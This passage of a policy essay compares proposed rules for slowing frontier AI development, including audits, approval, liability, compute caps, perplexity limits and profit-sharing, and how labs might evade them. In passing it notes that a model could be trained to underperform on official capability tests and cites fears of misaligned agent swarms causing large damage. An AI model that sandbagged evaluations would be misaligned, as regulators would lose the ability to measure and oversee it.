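Outsiders can't check how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to use its compute for post-training anyway. But Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and they could compare the delay with the original schedule. It is also too early to say whether rivals will respond, since Amodei announced the delay only on November 30.

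### Rules that leave the reward for size in place

Most safety rules that labs have accepted, and many that legislators have proposed, would make it safer to train or release a model but would not make larger models less valuable.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on compute, the size of training runs or the speed of progress. Amazon and the Chinese developers have not signed it.

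Audits can change incentives indirectly by making it harder for a lab to hide carelessness from customers, employees and other labs. But a lab that passes still gains as much from training a larger model, and may gain more if the audit makes that model easier to sell.

**Pre-release approval** would reduce the expected reward for training a model that might be rejected. Suppose a training run costs $1.25 billion, as Astra's may have, and there is a 20% chance that the government will block the model. The lab then needs about $1.56 billion in profit from a successful release to break even on average. An approval requirement therefore discourages dangerous models, but it discourages large models only if regulators are more likely to reject large ones.

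Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. None had become law by December 4. Government agencies or licensed testers could check compliance by examining each model. But a lab could avoid a rule that covers only releases by keeping its best model for internal research. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release a stronger model it was using internally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Amodei would therefore also let the government block internal use and training.

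**Liability** would make a lab pay for more of the harm it does to others. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that labs should be responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying new safety rules shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is necessary but not enough. The draft SAFE AI Act, another of the three proposals, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

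Courts would enforce liability after the harm, using the lab's own records. The lab could argue that it had been careful, or it might be unable to pay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic might survive a bill of $300 billion, but a lab already struggling to raise $20 billion could not pay it. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, the threat of larger damages adds little deterrence, so liability is weakest against the worst disasters.

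**Waiting periods** would reduce the advantage of having the first AI that can do AI research. Amodei proposes that labs be required to wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which Lifland expects would cause a delay of about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

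A lab could still sell the new model immediately, so the commercial reward for a larger run would remain. Auditors would need records of which models the lab's researchers were using. The lab might also avoid the wait by making many upgrades too small to count as significant. Lifland's estimate for the longer period assumes that the rule would cover even small improvements.

**A cap on the share of compute used for research** would slow labs down more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs log every job on their chips, that an independent auditor verify the totals, and that labs limit the share of compute they use to make models more capable. In Larsen and Dean's blog version, an example lab cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay very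 rapid, AI-driven progress by about a year.

A 15% cap wouldn't necessarily rule out a very large training run. The chips that trained Astra had about 14% of the computing power OpenAI owned or rented at the end of 2025, so a run of that size would have fit under the cap if OpenAI had stopped nearly all its other capability research.

The cap would also give labs a new reason to buy chips. A lab at the 15% limit would have to add 6.7 chips in total to get one more for research. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025. At that rate, a lab that cut its research share from 64% to 15% would regain its original research compute in just under a year. The labs with the most customers could recover fastest, because they would have a profitable use for the other 85%.

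Dean and Larsen consider their basic auditing method too easy to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of a lab's total compute, a lab that reported 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the rule allowed. It might do this by labeling capability research as safety research or by using chips the auditor didn't know about.

### Rules that make a larger run worth less

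An absolute limit on training compute would give each lab in the two-lab example a payoff of 5 instead of 2, because neither could choose the larger run.

If every government capped training at 10²⁷ FLOP per model, slightly above the estimate for Astra, models would still improve. Epoch AI assumes that training compute has been growing fivefold a year and that algorithms have been getting three times as efficient each year. On those assumptions, the effective compute behind the largest models has been growing 15-fold a year. Under the cap it would grow threefold a year, about 40% as fast on a logarithmic scale. It might grow even more slowly if better algorithms depend on larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

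A run of that size is hard to hide because it occupies around 100,000 of the newest chips for months. The cloud companies that own the chips could report it. But a lab could divide the work among specialist models and combine them, as DeepSeek did with V4. If each specialist counted as a separate run, the lab could put many times the permitted compute into the final model. The rule would have to cover everything a model had learned from, including its RL.

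OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting what pretraining achieves rather than how much compute it uses. He proposes common limits based partly on perplexity (e raised to the power of the model's loss), which measures how badly a model predicts text. A lab at the limit would gain nothing from a larger pretraining run. A more efficient algorithm wouldn't let the lab go further, but it could save money by reaching the limit with less compute, as in the fixed-standard case of the Jevons paradox.

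Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture progress after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that labs could game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable yet stay within a perplexity limit, because it would predict ordinary text worse. They would support perplexity limits as one part of a larger set of rules.

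The draft SAFE AI Act would also allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has recently risen by 14 points a year. If the limit were 7 points a year, a lab that gained 14 points from one very large run would have to wait up to two years to use the full improvement. Its rivals might have caught up by then, so smaller steps would become more attractive.

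The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could test models before release. But they would need a reliable measure of capability. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, according to Axios. A lab could also train a model to do badly on the official test. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the largest runs would be about 11 times as large by then.

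Labs could also reduce the prize for first place by agreeing to share it. In the two-lab example, first place is worth 10 and a larger run costs an extra 3. Suppose the winner has to give the loser a fraction s of the prize. If one lab goes larger while the other stays put, it gains 10 × (1 − s) − 3, compared with 5 if both stay put. Going larger is then worthwhile only if:

10 × (1 − s) − 3 > 5, or s < 0.2

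If the winner has to share more than 20%, neither lab wants to go larger, whatever the other does, even though both are free to. At 25%, for example, a lab that goes larger alone gets 4.5 instead of 5.

An auditor could check the payments against the winner's accounts, but the winner could report very little profit by spending its revenue on more compute. Anthropic made an operating loss over the first nine months of 2026, so a share of its operating profit would have been worth nothing. The agreement also wouldn't satisfy a lab that wants to be first because it doesn't trust its rival with powerful AI.

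In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a project that was close to building AGI, and to assist it instead, if the project shared its values and took safety seriously. If every lab made the same promise and believed the others, labs would have much less to lose by coming second. But each lab would judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, so it could easily find a reason to keep competing.

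### Competition law and protection for the leaders

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to train smaller models or share profits could be seen as doing that. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law that imposed the limit would avoid most of the problem, because the labs would be obeying the government rather than making a private deal. Until then, a lab can announce its own delay and hope that others follow, but negotiating with them over how long to wait would be legally risky.

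Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for everyone to slow down. Karpf accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't think the industry should police itself. His objection applies most strongly to rules that the leading labs write and to costly audits that large labs can afford more easily than small ones.

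A cap on training compute would do more to help followers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used about 1% of Astra's estimated compute, so DeepSeek could increase its runs about a hundredfold before reaching a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, while OpenAI's runs would have to stay near their current size. A cap on the share of a lab's compute that goes to training would instead favor whichever lab had the most chips and customers. Governments could exempt small developers from either rule, but they would have to stop large labs from working through small ones.

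### Rivalry with China

If the rule covers only American labs, a serious objection is that labs elsewhere would be free to catch up. US officials and labs worry that slowing down would give China the lead. Amodei says the US lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Larsen and Dean are right that a 15% cap would cause a year's delay, and Chinese labs continued at full speed, the cap could erase that lead.

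But Chinese labs might not continue at full speed if US labs slowed down, because they would have less to copy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that these labs learn partly from American models, either by training on the models' answers or by stealing algorithms and weights. Better security would also leave them less to copy, which is one reason Anthropic gave for its six-week delay. Amodei also wants stricter controls on chip exports, so that the United States could slow down for longer without losing its lead.

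These measures could provide months of extra time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States would need an agreement with China. Each government would then have to check that the other wasn't training larger models in secret, which is harder than auditing a company bound by its own country's laws. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys ways to do this, some of which one country could use without the other's help. The rivalry is therefore a strong argument against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against a delay of a few weeks or against preparing for an agreement.

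### Growth through inference

If training were limited, labs could still make progress by running more copies of their existing models. OpenAI's agents probably used less than 3% of Astra's training compute to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, so capping training runs at Astra's size wouldn't have stopped them. If agents like these can find better training methods, labs could keep improving their models without larger training runs.

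Dean and Larsen's cap on research compute would reduce this problem by counting the compute used by AI agents that do research as well as by training runs. The auditor would have to distinguish agents improving the next model from agents fixing bugs in a product. A lab could also have another company do the research as a paying customer, so that the work appeared in the lab's records as ordinary sales.

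Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit short of switching off the chips depends on verified records of how labs use them, because a lab could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. He therefore proposes starting with the records, which labs could begin keeping before anyone agrees on a limit and could use to prove that they had slowed down.
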